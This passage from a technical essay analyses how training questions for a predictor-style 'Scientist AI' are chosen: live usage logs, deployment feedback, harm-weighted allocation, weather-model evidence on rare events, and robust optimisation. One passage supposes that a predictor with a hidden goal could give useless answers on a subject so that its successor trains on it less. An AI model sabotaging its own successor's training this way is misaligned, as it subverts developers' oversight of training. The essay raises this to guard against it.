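Changes in a whole population are even harder to interpret, because λ can shift without any individual changing what they ask. Suppose 100 programmers use a system and half of their questions are about code. If 300 other people join and 10% of their questions are about code, the overall share falls from 50% to 20%, assuming everyone asks equally often. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), which covers India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, reports that Brazilian conversations split almost evenly between work and other purposes in early 2023. The share unrelated to work later rose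 to about 80%, similar to the other three countries, where the split had been stable since mid-2024. New users could explain the rise, but so could a change in what existing users wanted.

Comparing logs from different sources can make usage appear to have shifted. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) compares Australian conversations in WildChat with OpenAI's global usage figures. Self-expression makes up 41% of the Australian conversations unrelated to work, but 11% of the global ones. Someone who used the global figures for one year and WildChat for the next might conclude that self-expression's share had almost quadrupled.

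*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) comes closest to identifying a cause, because the researchers assigned participants to different versions of ChatGPT. Among participants who could talk about whatever they liked, those with an engaging voice mode made more small talk and asked fewer factual questions, and the voice mode probably caused the difference. The study also found that heavier users made more small talk, but that may be because people who enjoy small talk use ChatGPT more.

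The experiment shows that a system's design can change what people ask, but it varied the interface rather than the accuracy of the answers. None of these studies tests whether people ask less about a topic after a bad answer, or ask harder questions after a good one. OpenAI's replay experiments, described earlier, suggest that the mix of questions usually changes little from one version of ChatGPT to the next.

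### Can the Scientist AI learn from live logs?

Retraining on recent questions may conflict with a central rule of the Scientist AI. Requirement 3.36 in Bengio and colleagues' 2026 paper forbids any training signal that rewards, penalises, ranks or selects a predictor because of the consequences of deploying its answers. The rule covers consequences that have happened, that the predictor forecasts, or that somebody wants. It applies to the training objective, network updates, and the choice of which saved version (checkpoint) to keep.

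The rule removes the incentive in the World Cup example. If training rewarded a predictor for forecasts that came true after release, it could also reward the predictor for making them come true. Bengio and colleagues therefore train each predictor on a fixed dataset. Developers may record what happens after release, but only as ordinary observations in a larger dataset for a later training run. Training can still include questions about the consequences of an answer, as long as it scores the predictor on how close its answers are to the posterior, not on whether the consequences are good.

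Bengio and colleagues don't discuss drawing training questions from live logs, so the rest of this argument is an inference from their rules. If q follows a live log that depends on the predictor's earlier answers, the training objective depends on the consequences of deployment. Whether this breaks the rule depends on how developers use the log.

The clearest violation would be to choose between checkpoints by their error on the questions each one attracted. Suppose two checkpoints both have a squared error of 0.02 except on the night nurses' questions, which would normally make up 25% of use. On those, checkpoint A has an error of 0.10 and checkpoint B has 0.30. The nurses keep using A but mostly stop using B, where their share falls to 2%. B's average error is then about 0.026 and A's is 0.04, so this method would choose B, even though B is worse on the nurses' questions and no better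 on the rest.

| | Error on nurses' questions | Nurses' share of its own log | Average error on its own log | Average error on the original mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint A | 0.10 | 25% | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Checkpoint B | 0.30 | 2% | 0.026 | 0.090 |

B looks better on its own log because its answers drove the nurses away. Choosing a predictor this way selects for a consequence of its answers, and Bengio and colleagues explicitly rule out choosing checkpoints by their error after deployment. Scoring both predictors on the same fixed set of questions avoids the problem.

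Updating a single predictor on logged questions is a less clear case. If the target for each question is still the posterior, each update only reduces the error on questions people have already asked, and none rewards a wrong answer or an attempt to influence what people ask. A narrow reading of Requirement 3.36 might permit this. But the limited network in the retention example drifted from 0.52 to 0.87 through such updates, without any reward for driving people away. Elsewhere, Bengio and colleagues describe their training process as having no feedback loop in which a predictor's released answers generate training gradients. A live log would create one, because the answers influence the questions and the questions determine the gradients. The safer reading is that live logs should not feed into a run still in progress.

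Waiting for the next run slows the loop but doesn't remove it, because version 1's answers still influence version 2's training questions. Bengio and colleagues allow later observations to be added to the dataset, but that doesn't settle whether later questions can be added to q. If the dataset records that a doctor asked about a rare disease, this is evidence about the world and can change the posterior. Adding the same question to q changes only how much the network practises it. If version 1 had a hidden goal, it could give useless answers about a subject so that version 2 would practise it less. The log would make this possible but wouldn't give version 1 a reason to do it.

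Logs also conflict with the rule, described earlier, that q must not favour one future over another without a basis in the prior. Suppose people ask whether next week's lottery will draw the number 7 more often than they ask about 38. If nothing in the prior or the past distinguishes the two numbers, q must weight both questions equally, but a raw log would give more weight to the question about 7. For each logged question, a developer could add the same question about every other number. This is easy for a lottery, but Bengio and colleagues warn that most of these symmetries are complex, because swapping one outcome for another has to preserve the logic of the whole world.

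A reasonable compromise is to freeze the question mix before each run and use logs only from earlier versions. Developers could also count only the first question each new user asks. In the example with new arrivals, this would put questions about the liver disease at 10% rather than 2.7%, and it would exclude questions the system suggested. But it would also miss the harder questions that people ask only once they trust the system.

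### Why consistent answers don't settle the question mix

Bengio and colleagues have a separate rule for predictions that change the events they are about. Definition 3.41 states a consistency constraint. With a for the answer that the system releases, it requires

a = Q(y | x, do(release a as the answer to this question))

Here "do" means that the predictor treats releasing an answer as an action and works out its effects. The answer it releases must still be its answer after accounting for those effects.

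Suppose a higher estimate makes the consultant treat a patient sooner, so that the probability of needing intensive care is 0.6 − 0.5 × a, where a is the estimate the system releases. If it releases 0.6, the probability falls to 0.3, so the estimate was too high. If it releases 0.3, the probability is 0.45, so the estimate was too low. Only an estimate of 0.4 matches the probability that results from releasing it, because 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4.

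There can be more than one consistent answer. Suppose people rush to buy a drug if the system gives a probability of at least 0.5 that the pharmacy will run out. If the probability of running out is 0.9 with the rush and 0.1 without it, both 0.9 and 0.1 are consistent answers. The scaffold, the ordinary program that surrounds the predictor and releases its answers, must choose between them using explicit, audited criteria, such as preferring the answer with the lower predicted risk of harm.

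There may also be no consistent answer. Suppose the consultant comes only if the estimate is at least 0.5, and the visit lowers the risk from 0.6 to 0.1. Any estimate below 0.5 is too low, and any other is too high. The scaffold can release the closest answer, just under 0.5.

The constraint applies to one question at a time, after someone has asked it. It determines what number to give the nurse, but not how often nurses will ask or how much training their questions should get. An answer of 0.4 is equally consistent whether she asks again every night or never uses the system again. Perdomo and colleagues' stable point, by contrast, is a property of the whole distribution, including how common each kind of question is.

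A system could therefore satisfy Definition 3.41 on every question while the share of questions about the liver disease fell from 10% to 2%. The predictor could forecast the fall if asked, since "the nurse will ask again tomorrow" is a valid statement y. But the constraint doesn't require developers to act on that forecast or to change q.

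## Does training on observed demand neglect rare, high-stakes questions?

A log of users' questions shows how often people ask each one, but not how much a wrong answer would hurt them. If developers train in proportion to demand, a request about opening hours counts as much as a request about a drug overdose. Questions that are rare but dangerous to get wrong may then get too little training. How much harm this does depends on whether practice on common questions also improves the answers to rare ones, and on whether the data contain enough evidence to answer the rare ones.

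### Dividing training by expected harm

The stakes of a question are the harm that a wrong answer would cause. Summed over all kinds of question, the expected harm per question in use is

harm = Σ λ × s × e

where λ is how often users ask each kind, s is its stakes, and e is the predictor's average error on it, here the squared distance from the posterior. Making harm proportional to error is a simplification. Answering 0.85 instead of 0.90 may change nothing about a patient's treatment, while a slightly larger error could tip the decision.

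Suppose the error on each kind of question falls as n^(−b), where n is the number of training questions of that kind, and practice on one kind does nothing for the others. With b = 0.5, four times as many questions halve the error. One more training question of a given kind then lowers the expected harm by about

b × λ × s × n^(−1−b)

In the best split, this amount is the same for every kind. Otherwise the developers could lower the harm by swapping a question of one kind for a question of another. So n^(1+b) has to be proportional to λ × s, which means that

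best share of training ∝ (λ × s)^(1/(1+b))

The unusual liver disease again makes up 1 in 1,000 deployed questions. Suppose missing it is often fatal, so its stakes are 10,000, compared with 1 for everything else. The developers can train on at most a million questions, and b is 0.5, so the exponent is 2/3.

| How developers divide the training | Disease's share | Error on the disease | Error on the rest | Average error in use | Expected harm |
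|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to demand | 0.1% | 0.0316 | 0.0010 | 0.00103 | 0.317 |
| For the lowest average error | 1% | 0.0100 | 0.0010 | 0.00101 | 0.10 |
| For the lowest expected harm | 82% | 0.0011 | 0.0024 | 0.00237 | 0.013 |

The first few thousand training questions on a subject improve the predictor more than the last few thousand. Giving a rare subject a larger share of the training questions than its share of use therefore reduces the average error more than following demand does. The improvement in average error is tiny, but the expected harm falls by two thirds.

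The harm-weighted split reduces expected harm to about a twenty-fourth of its level under the demand-based split, but it more than doubles the average error. A developer who looked only at average error would reject it.

A rough estimate of the stakes is enough here, even though nobody can measure them precisely. If the stakes are 10,000, giving the disease half of the training leads to an expected harm of 0.016, and giving it a tenth leads to 0.033. If the developers give it 82% because they estimate the stakes at 10,000, but the true figure is 100, the expected harm is 0.0025. Matching demand would lead to 0.0042, and the best share for those stakes, 18%, would lead to 0.0013. The value of b also matters little, since at stakes of 10,000 the disease's best share falls only from 89% to 76% as b rises from 0.1 to 1.

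The number of separate subjects the rare questions cover matters much more. Suppose the same 0.1% of use is spread evenly over 1,000 diseases, each of which needs its own practice. Matching a million training questions to demand gives each disease one question, and the expected harm is 10. The best split gives these diseases 98% of the training questions and still leaves an expected harm of 0.33. A million questions can't cover that many subjects well unless practice on one disease helps with the others.

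### When practice carries over

Suppose each common question teaches the network as much about the liver disease as a fraction t of a question on the disease itself. The n for the disease is then the number of questions about it plus t times the number of common ones. (This leaves out any help in the other direction.)

| Value of a common question (t) | Harm, training by demand | Harm, best split | Disease's share in the best split |
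|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.317 | 0.0134 | 82% |
| 0.01 | 0.096 | 0.0134 | 82% |
| 0.1 | 0.032 | 0.0133 | 81% |
| 0.5 | 0.015 | 0.0127 | 71% |
| 0.9 | 0.0115 | 0.0115 | 9% |

Even a t of 0.01 cuts the harm from following demand by 70%, because there are 999 common questions for every one about the disease. The best share hardly changes until t is large, but missing it does less harm as t grows. Compared with following demand, the best split reduces harm by three fifths at t = 0.1 and by only a sixth at t = 0.5. The case against training on demand is therefore strong when very little practice carries over, and weakens as more does.

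Assuming a fixed t may be too optimistic when the rare case breaks the pattern that common cases share. Suppose a positive blood test makes every common liver disease more likely but makes an unusual one less likely. Training on common questions would then teach the network to raise its probability for the unusual disease after a positive test, when it should lower it, and more common questions would reinforce this error. So we need evidence about which rare cases benefit from training on common ones.

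### Rare messages to a large chatbot

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how often people show signs of a mental health emergency or of unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. The last column of the table shows how many messages with these signs a training set of one million messages would contain if developers sampled it in proportion to use.

| Signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Messages per million |
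|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 500 |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 100 |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 300 |

(The 0.15% for suicide counts only users with explicit signs of planning or intent, while the 0.05% also includes messages with implicit signs.)

These small shares represent many people. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports that more than 900 million people use ChatGPT each week. If the earlier shares still held, about 1.35 million of them would show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week, and about 630,000 would show signs of psychosis or mania.

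If a bad reply to a message with signs of suicidal thoughts did 2,000 times as much harm as a bad reply to an ordinary message, and training on one kind didn't improve replies to the other, the allocation rule would give half of all training to messages with those signs. A factor of 2,000 doesn't seem extreme when a life may be at risk. But a language model surely learns a good deal about sensitive conversations from ordinary ones, so the right share is probably much lower.

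Rare messages are also hard to find in a log. Suppose 50 of 100,000 messages show signs of suicidal thoughts, and a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It finds 45 real cases along with about 1,000 false alarms, so developers who trained on everything it flagged would mostly be training on false alarms. OpenAI describes this trade-off between catching real cases and avoiding false alarms, and warns that its estimates could change significantly as its methods improve.

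Because ordinary traffic contains so few of these conversations, OpenAI also tests its models on more than 1,000 in each area, chosen because they are likely to produce bad responses. The table shows how an updated GPT-5 compares with the previous version on these tests, alongside OpenAI's estimate of the improvement in real traffic.

| Area | Acceptable responses before | After | Fall in failures on the tests | Estimated fall in real traffic |
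|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% | 91% | 61% | 65% |
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 27% | 92% | 89% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% | 94% | about 80% |

Targeted work can evidently improve a model's handling of rare conversations a great deal. But the tests are a poor guide to how often the model fails in practice, and OpenAI says their error rates don't represent average traffic. We also can't tell from the tests how much of the improvement came from training on more of these conversations, because OpenAI changed the product too, for instance by sending some sensitive conversations to safer models.

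Reference answers are also hard to get right. Clinicians who rated the model's responses agreed with each other only 71 to 77% of the time. Giving such questions more weight in training also gives more weight to any mistakes in their reference answers.

### Forecasting the worst cases from a small test

A pre-release test may be too small to include any of the questions on which a system fails badly. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the risk from such questions without seeing them. For each test query, they measure the probability that a language model produces a certain kind of harmful output. A query that looks safe in one trial may still have a small chance of producing such output. They use the highest probabilities in the test to estimate how quickly the risk grows with more queries.

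They found that −log p for the worst queries tends to shrink by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the worst 1% have a p of at least 0.001 and the worst 0.1% have a p of at least 0.01. In natural logarithms, −log p falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. Two more tenfold steps, to 100,000 queries, bring it to about 2.05, so the worst query in a deployment of that size should have a p of about 0.13. The actual method fits a line to the ten highest values in the test.

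The researchers used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, and the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth in 86% of their tests on misuse. Over a wider range of test and deployment sizes, it was that close 72% of the time. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the queries instead of only the worst. A forecast with such a wide margin of error is still much more informative than a test with no failures.

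The forecasts assume that test queries come from the same mix as deployed queries. Jones and colleagues had a language model write the deployed queries. They didn't study what happens when the mix changes, and they note that users may adapt to a new model. The method could also miss a danger confined to a very rare subject. If no test query is about the liver disease, the ten worst queries all concern other subjects, and the line fitted to them contains no information about the disease.

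This would be harder to apply to a predictor. A language model's harmful output can often be recognised when it appears, but a predictor's answer of 0.02 looks the same whether the correct posterior is 0.02 or 0.34. Developers would have to extrapolate the size of the predictor's errors, which would require reference answers to the test questions.

### What weather models learn from ordinary weather

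Weather forecasting provides more direct evidence of whether training on common cases prepares a model for rare ones, because researchers can remove one kind of event from the training data and then test the model on it. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues did this with the AI model FourCastNet in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025). They removed every moment in the records from 1979 to 2015 when the air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa), which roughly excluded all Category 3 to 5 tropical cyclones. They then tested the model on 20 storms of Category 5, the strongest class, whose pressure falls below 970 hPa.

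The model trained without strong storms forecast global weather about as well as the one trained on everything, and it was just as good at predicting the storms' paths. But its forecasts of their pressure barely went below 980 hPa. When a forecast started from a storm already stronger than any in its training data, the model predicted that the storm would weaken, and nothing in the forecast suggested that it was unreliable. Another model, trained with the same amount of data removed at random but all the strong storms kept, did about as well as the full one, so the smaller training set alone doesn't explain the failure.

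In two further versions, the researchers removed strong storms from only one ocean region, either the North Atlantic or the Western Pacific. These models predicted Category 5 storms in that region much better than the model trained without strong storms from any region. For 3 of the 13 storms tested in the Western Pacific, the model trained without that region's strong storms was about as good as the one trained on everything. Training on strong storms outside the tropics did not make up for the missing tropical ones, even though their pressure falls just as low, probably because different physical processes drive them.

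*Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in a real disaster. In April 2024, the area around Dubai had 60 mm of rain in 12 hours, though the most in the training data for that area was 33 mm. The AI models GraphCast and AIFS both forecast more than 50 mm five days ahead. To find out how, the researchers trained GraphCast further on data in which they had capped the rain from similar storms elsewhere at 30 mm. Its forecast for Dubai then dropped to slightly above 30 mm, while its global accuracy barely changed. GraphCast had apparently learned about heavy rain in Dubai from heavy rain in other places, not from lighter rain in Dubai.

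The value of t in the earlier table depends on which common cases we mean. It was high for strong storms in another ocean and close to zero for weak storms in the same ocean. By analogy, a predictor might learn a lot about one kind of severe liver failure from questions about another kind, but little from any number of questions about mild cases. A training mix that follows demand would contain mostly mild cases.

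Including extreme examples in the training data is not always enough, either. GraphCast forecast only 30 to 60 mm of rain for five storms that each brought more than 90 mm, although its training data included similar storms with up to 126 mm. Sun and colleagues attribute part of the shortfall to the way such models smooth out fine detail, and more examples of heavy rain might not fix that.

Averages can hide these failures on a large scale. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, compared three AI models with HRES, a leading model that calculates the weather from physical equations. The AI models mostly had lower average errors in 2020. On the roughly 250,000 occasions when heat, cold or wind broke a local record, HRES was better at almost every forecast range, and the AI models' errors grew with the margin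 by which the record fell. (Testing only on events that turned out to be extreme favours a model that predicts extremes too often. The researchers therefore also selected cases by what each model had forecast, and HRES still did better.)

Results from newer models are more encouraging for some questions. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested models that produce many possible forecasts instead of one. For about 90% of 41 tropical cyclones in 2025, the best of these models, FGN, gave a higher probability to the places where the storm went than the leading physics-based system did. Its advantage was larger near cyclones than over the whole globe, even though cyclones cover only about 0.5% of the map in climate simulations. It still underestimated the strongest winds.

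This difference between path and strength makes sense if a model can learn from common cases whatever they share with rare ones. The large-scale winds that steer a cyclone are also present in ordinary weather, but extreme strength occurs only in extreme storms. Unusual paths are harder to predict, however. According to *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025), the AI model Pangu-Weather predicts cyclone paths better than physics-based models overall, but worse for the rare storms that turn suddenly.

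Developers can also add rare cases deliberately. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes a model trained on global weather and a worldwide database of past cyclones. Its forecasts of path, strength and size were as accurate as those that leading operational models made a day or more later. The improvement in forecasting strength is notable because models trained on general weather do this badly, though the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the database from that of the model's design.

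### When the evidence itself is missing

Removing strong storms from a weather model's training data takes away both evidence about those storms and practice at predicting them. When a predictor's dataset is fixed, the choice of training questions affects only the practice, so asking about the liver disease more often adds no patients to the records.

To estimate directly how probable a disease is given some condition x, we need patients who have x. About 384 of them are enough to estimate this probability to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. At the clinic, about 1% of patients have jaundice and a positive test, so a sample of about 38,500 patients will contain enough. If only one patient in a million has x, we need a sample of about 384 million patients.

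Greiner and colleagues prove a general version of this for measuring a model's score on users' questions. They assume the questions arrive without answers, so the developer must work out each answer from records. To estimate the score within 0.05 with 95% confidence, their Theorem 4 requires about 3,500 questions sampled from λ. The developer then collects records until about 38,000 match each question's condition. Rarity doesn't affect the number of questions, but the theorem sets no limit on how many records the developer will need.

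Corollary 5 gives a limit when every condition that users ask about has at least some minimum probability. The number of records needed is then about

76,000 / minimum probability of a condition

That is 7.6 million records if the rarest condition occurs in 1% of patients, and 76 billion if it occurs in one patient in a million. These bounds are conservative, so fewer records may be enough in practice. They apply to scoring a model rather than training one, but Greiner and colleagues point out that learning from unanswered questions has the same problem.

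The developer can't avoid the problem by ignoring rare conditions, because users may still ask about them often, and we can't infer the answer from how rare a condition is. For example, a gene that one person in a million carries may cause a disease in every carrier, in which case the probability of the disease given the gene is 1.

A question can be rare because people seldom ask it, because few relevant cases are recorded, or both. Nurses may seldom ask about an overdose of a common painkiller, but hospitals have treated thousands of cases, so training on more questions about it can improve the predictor's answers. More training questions alone can't help much with a new infection that has only three recorded patients, even if many people ask about it.

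Suppose two of those three patients needed intensive care. If every rate from 0 to 1 was equally likely beforehand, the posterior probability that the next patient will need it is 0.6. The true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.9. Training on this question a million times would bring the network's answer closer to 0.6, but not to the true rate. The expected squared distance between 0.6 and the true rate is 0.04, and training can't reduce it.

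Thin records can matter more than how training is divided. Suppose the records on the liver disease in the first example are equally thin, and we measure error from the true rate. The thin records add 0.001 × 10,000 × 0.04, or 0.4, to the expected harm, however the developers set q. The total is then 0.717 if they follow demand and 0.413 if they use the harm-weighted split, so the better split removes about two fifths of the harm instead of 96%.

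Knowledge of how the world works can partly make up for missing records. In Greiner and colleagues' example with 20 independent findings, records of ordinary patients were enough to answer a question about a combination of findings that almost nobody has. Zhang and colleagues similarly attribute the success of HRES on record-breaking weather to its physical equations, which still hold in conditions that nobody has observed. But the assumption of independence or the equations must also be right for the rare case, which is difficult to check with few records of it.

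In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) use a weather model to create extreme storms that never happened. They made small changes to the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022, and produced a storm that followed a path like Hurricane Sandy's in 2012, with a pressure more than 20 hPa lower. They suggest that such storms could serve as synthetic training data.

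The world model in the 2025 Scientist AI proposal could simulate rare patients in much the same way. If its theories correctly describe how the liver works, they may imply a reliable answer for a combination of findings that no recorded patient has had. If the theories give different answers for that combination, the simulated patients will reflect those differences, and the network will learn to average over them. Resolving the differences would require records of real patients or an experiment.

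## How can one training mix serve both common and high-stakes questions?

Developers can draw most training questions from their estimate of what the predictor will be asked, and reserve a fixed share for a list of question types that are dangerous to get wrong.

### A mixture with a guaranteed minimum

Let a be the share reserved for the list, and let r be how the list divides that share among its types. The training distribution is then

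q = (1 − a) × λ + a × r

The second term can't be negative, so q is at least (1 − a) × λ for every kind of question, and the density ratio λ / q is at most 1 / (1 − a). If a is 0.2, the ratio is at most 1.25, so the average error in use is at most 25% higher than the training error.

Suppose the clinic's list has 20 types, which divide the 20% equally.

| Type of question | Share of use (λ) | Share of training (q) | Density ratio (λ / q) |
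|---|---|---|---|
| Hepatitis, given jaundice and a positive test (not listed) | 30% | 24% | 1.25 |
| Unusual liver disease (listed) | 0.1% | 1.08% | 0.09 |
| Overdose of a common painkiller (listed) | 0.01% | 1.008% | 0.01 |

Each listed type gets at least 1% of the training questions, however rarely people ask about it, so the error on that type is at most 100 times the training error. To guarantee a squared error below 0.01 on the liver disease, the developers need a training error below 0.0001. When the disease made up only 1 in 100,000 training questions, they needed a training error below 0.0000001.

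The mixture also gives much of the benefit of the harm-weighted split. Under the same assumptions as before (a million training questions, stakes of 10,000 and no carry-over between subjects), this list cuts the expected harm from 0.317 to about 0.10. If the whole 20% went to the disease, the expected harm would be 0.023, compared with 0.013 for the best possible split.

All this assumes the developers know λ. If real demand for some type is up to k times their estimate, the density ratio can reach k / (1 − a). For example, if nurses ask twice as many questions as estimated in the scenario table, the ratio for their questions can reach 2.5. The ratio still has no bound for a type missing from both the demand estimate and the list.

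### Giving more weight to the worst group

Fixed shares may give an easy type more practice than it needs and a hard one too little. Distributionally robust optimisation, or DRO, adjusts the weights during training. It replaces the average loss with the average loss of whichever group currently does worst:

minimise over networks: the largest value, over all groups g, of the average loss on g

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, give a practical way to do this. The developer starts with a weight for each group and repeats three steps:

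1. Draw a training example and compute its loss.
2. Multiply the weight of its group by e^(step size × loss), then rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1.
3. Adjust the network to reduce the loss, by an amount proportional to the group's weight.

Suppose two groups start with equal weights, their losses are 0.1 and 0.8, and the step size is 1. After one example from each, the weights are 0.33 and 0.67. The second group's weight grows more slowly as the network improves on that group.

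Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO on three tasks in which a misleading clue usually gives the right answer. In one, a network must tell waterbirds from landbirds, and most waterbirds appear against water. Only 56 of the 4,795 training photos show a waterbird on land. The other two tasks were to identify hair colour in photos of celebrities and to decide whether one sentence contradicts another. They compared group DRO with ordinary training and with balanced training, which draws equally from every group.

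| Task | Worst group: ordinary | Worst group: balanced | Worst group: DRO | Average: ordinary | Average: DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% | 97.0% | 93.5% |
| Hair colour | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% | 94.9% | 92.9% |
| Sentences | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% | 82.8% | 81.4% |

Balanced training achieved most of the gain on the two photo tasks but failed on the sentence task, where it seems to have overemphasised the rare group at the expense of the others. The photo results are encouraging for a simple mixture with fixed shares, and *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021) found that balancing gives competitive accuracy on the group where a model does worst.

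The gains also depended on keeping the networks from fitting their training data perfectly. Once a network had memorised every photo, the training loss was near zero for all the groups, so there was no worst group left to favour. On the hair-colour task, worst-group accuracy in that case was 41.1% with or without DRO. Stopping training early raised the DRO figure to 88.3%. A predictor that practises on endless simulated patients can't memorise them all, so memorisation is more of a danger for questions that depend on a few recorded cases.

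*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that group DRO improved average group accuracy on most datasets, but by less than expected from its reputation. Group DRO often needed several hundred passes through the data, and sometimes more than a thousand.

### When the worst loss is not the worst mistake

A predictor has a problem that a bird classifier mostly avoids. If the reference answers are outcomes, even a perfect answer has a loss. For a question with posterior p and answer Q, the expected squared loss is

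p × (1 − p) + (Q − p)²

Suppose the predictor correctly answers 0.50 on one type of question, so its expected loss is 0.25. On another type it answers 0.40 when the posterior is 0.10, so its expected loss is 0.18, with 0.09 from its error and 0.09 from the uncertainty of the outcome. DRO would put increasing weight on the first type, where the predictor's expected loss is already as low as it can be.

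*Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (2022) instead proposes comparing groups by regret, which is the loss minus the lowest loss that any available model could achieve. The regrets here are 0 and 0.09, so training would focus on the second type. In an example built to show the difference, the largest regret was 0.21 with DRO and 0.03 with the regret-based method. However, developers can calculate regret only if they can estimate the lowest achievable loss, which for this predictor requires estimating the posterior.

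DRO also doesn't account for stakes. If their losses are equal, it gives a trivial question the same weight as one where a wrong answer could be fatal. Developers can multiply each group's loss by its stakes, but a group with high stakes and sparse records could then take up most of the training without improving.

### Choosing the wrong groups

The obvious way to choose groups, by seeing who gets worse answers, can backfire, as Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) show in *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*. In one of their four tasks, a network detects fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. The researchers selected training images in which pacemakers usually went with the disease. The pattern held for 95% of patients of one sex and 80% of the other, so a network that relied on pacemakers did worse for the second.

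Grouping the patients by sex didn't address the cause. Across the four tasks and four correction methods, grouping by the attribute with the visible gap, such as sex, made overall results worse than no correction in 10 of 16 experiments. Grouping by the misleading clue and the correct answer together usually helped. It also narrowed the gap more than grouping by the attribute itself did.

Splitting groups more finely made no significant difference. *STaR-DRO* (2026), which applies a related method to a language model, also found that how finely the groups were split mattered little. Errors in the group labels did some harm once they affected more than 10% of examples, but Alloula and colleagues' reweighting methods still beat ordinary training. Their tasks were partly artificial, and they knew the cause of each gap because they had created it.

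At the clinic, the predictor might do badly on night nurses' questions because many of those questions leave out the test result. A developer who adds more night nurses' questions will also add many complete ones, which the predictor already answers well. The developer would do better to group questions by whether the test result is missing, regardless of who asks them.

### Training without group labels

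*Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) compares two methods that don't need a group label on every training example. The first is a version of DRO that concentrates at each step on the fraction of examples with the highest losses. The paper's own method trains a network briefly, collects the examples it gets wrong, and trains a second network with those examples repeated many times.

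On the bird task, worst-group accuracy was 72.6% with ordinary training, 75.9% with the unlabelled version of DRO, and 86.7% with training twice. Averaged over four tasks, training twice closed 75% of the gap between ordinary training and group DRO. Liu and colleagues found that DRO kept changing which examples it weighted more heavily, while training twice kept the set fixed.

But they still needed some labelled examples to choose the settings, such as how long to train the first network. When they chose settings by average accuracy instead, training twice gave a worst-group accuracy of only 62.5%, lower than ordinary training did. A set of 119 labelled photos was enough to avoid this. A predictor's developers could therefore avoid most of the labelling, but they would still have to decide which groups matter.

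Wrong reference answers cause more trouble. In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) trained networks to predict whether defendants would reoffend. After removing the 1,000 hardest examples, they reversed 20% of the remaining labels. This barely affected ordinary training but made the unlabelled versions of DRO much less accurate and very unstable. These methods give extra weight to examples with high loss, and a wrong label produces a high loss.

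Their remedy is to ignore a small fraction of the examples with the highest losses. It worked on their data, but it could be dangerous for a predictor. If the network gives a 1% chance to a disaster that then happens, that example also has a very high loss, and the filter might discard it. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) uses a small, carefully labelled set to decide which other examples to give weight to. The method's worst-group accuracy fell only slightly when up to 40% of the labels outside that set were wrong.

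### Searching for questions the predictor gets wrong

These methods only reweight questions that the developers already have, but a search can find new ones. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) searches for small changes to the numbers that represent a prompt inside a language model that make the model respond badly. Training then gives the most weight to the worst cases, on the grounds that an average underemphasises rare failures. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) groups reasoning problems by difficulty and trains for the group on which the model does worst. Both methods are for models that write text, so they are only indirect evidence about a predictor.

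A predictor's developers could start from a real question and change one detail at a time, for instance by adding a pregnancy, removing a test result or doubling a dose. They could then use the consistency check described earlier to find the questions on which the network's immediate answer differs most from the slower answer it gets by averaging over explanations.

Searches also find questions that nobody would ask, such as the one about dyeing a patient's skin yellow. Developers can limit how much training goes to such questions by giving the search its own small share. If the list gets 15% of the training and the search gets 5%, the density ratio for demand is still at most 1.25.

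For the Scientist AI, developers would also have to add the matching questions about interchangeable outcomes, as with the logged questions about the lottery.

### Weighting questions or selecting outcomes

Giving a question extra weight in training doesn't change its ideal answer, provided that the reference answers are correct, but giving extra weight to one outcome does. Suppose 10,000 patients take a drug and 100 of them have a severe reaction.

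| Training set | With a reaction | Without | Answer the network learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every patient once | 100 | 9,900 | 0.01 |
| Every patient 99 times | 9,900 | 980,100 | 0.01 |
| Patients with a reaction 99 times, others once | 9,900 | 9,900 | 0.50 |

The second row gives the network more practice on questions about the drug. The third, which statisticians call sampling by outcome, teaches the network to predict a 50% risk when the true risk is 1%.

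Developers could easily choose high-stakes questions by their outcomes without meaning to. If a hospital writes its questions about a drug from incident reports, every patient in those questions will have been harmed. To avoid this, it should ask about everyone who took the drug, whatever happened to them.

Sampling by outcome can still be useful when the event is so rare that a plain sample would contain hardly any cases. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, recommend corrections for estimates of rare events such as wars and epidemics. The basic correction uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p). If the event's true share is τ and its share of the training sample is m, the developer subtracts

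ln[m / (1 − m)] − ln[τ / (1 − τ)]

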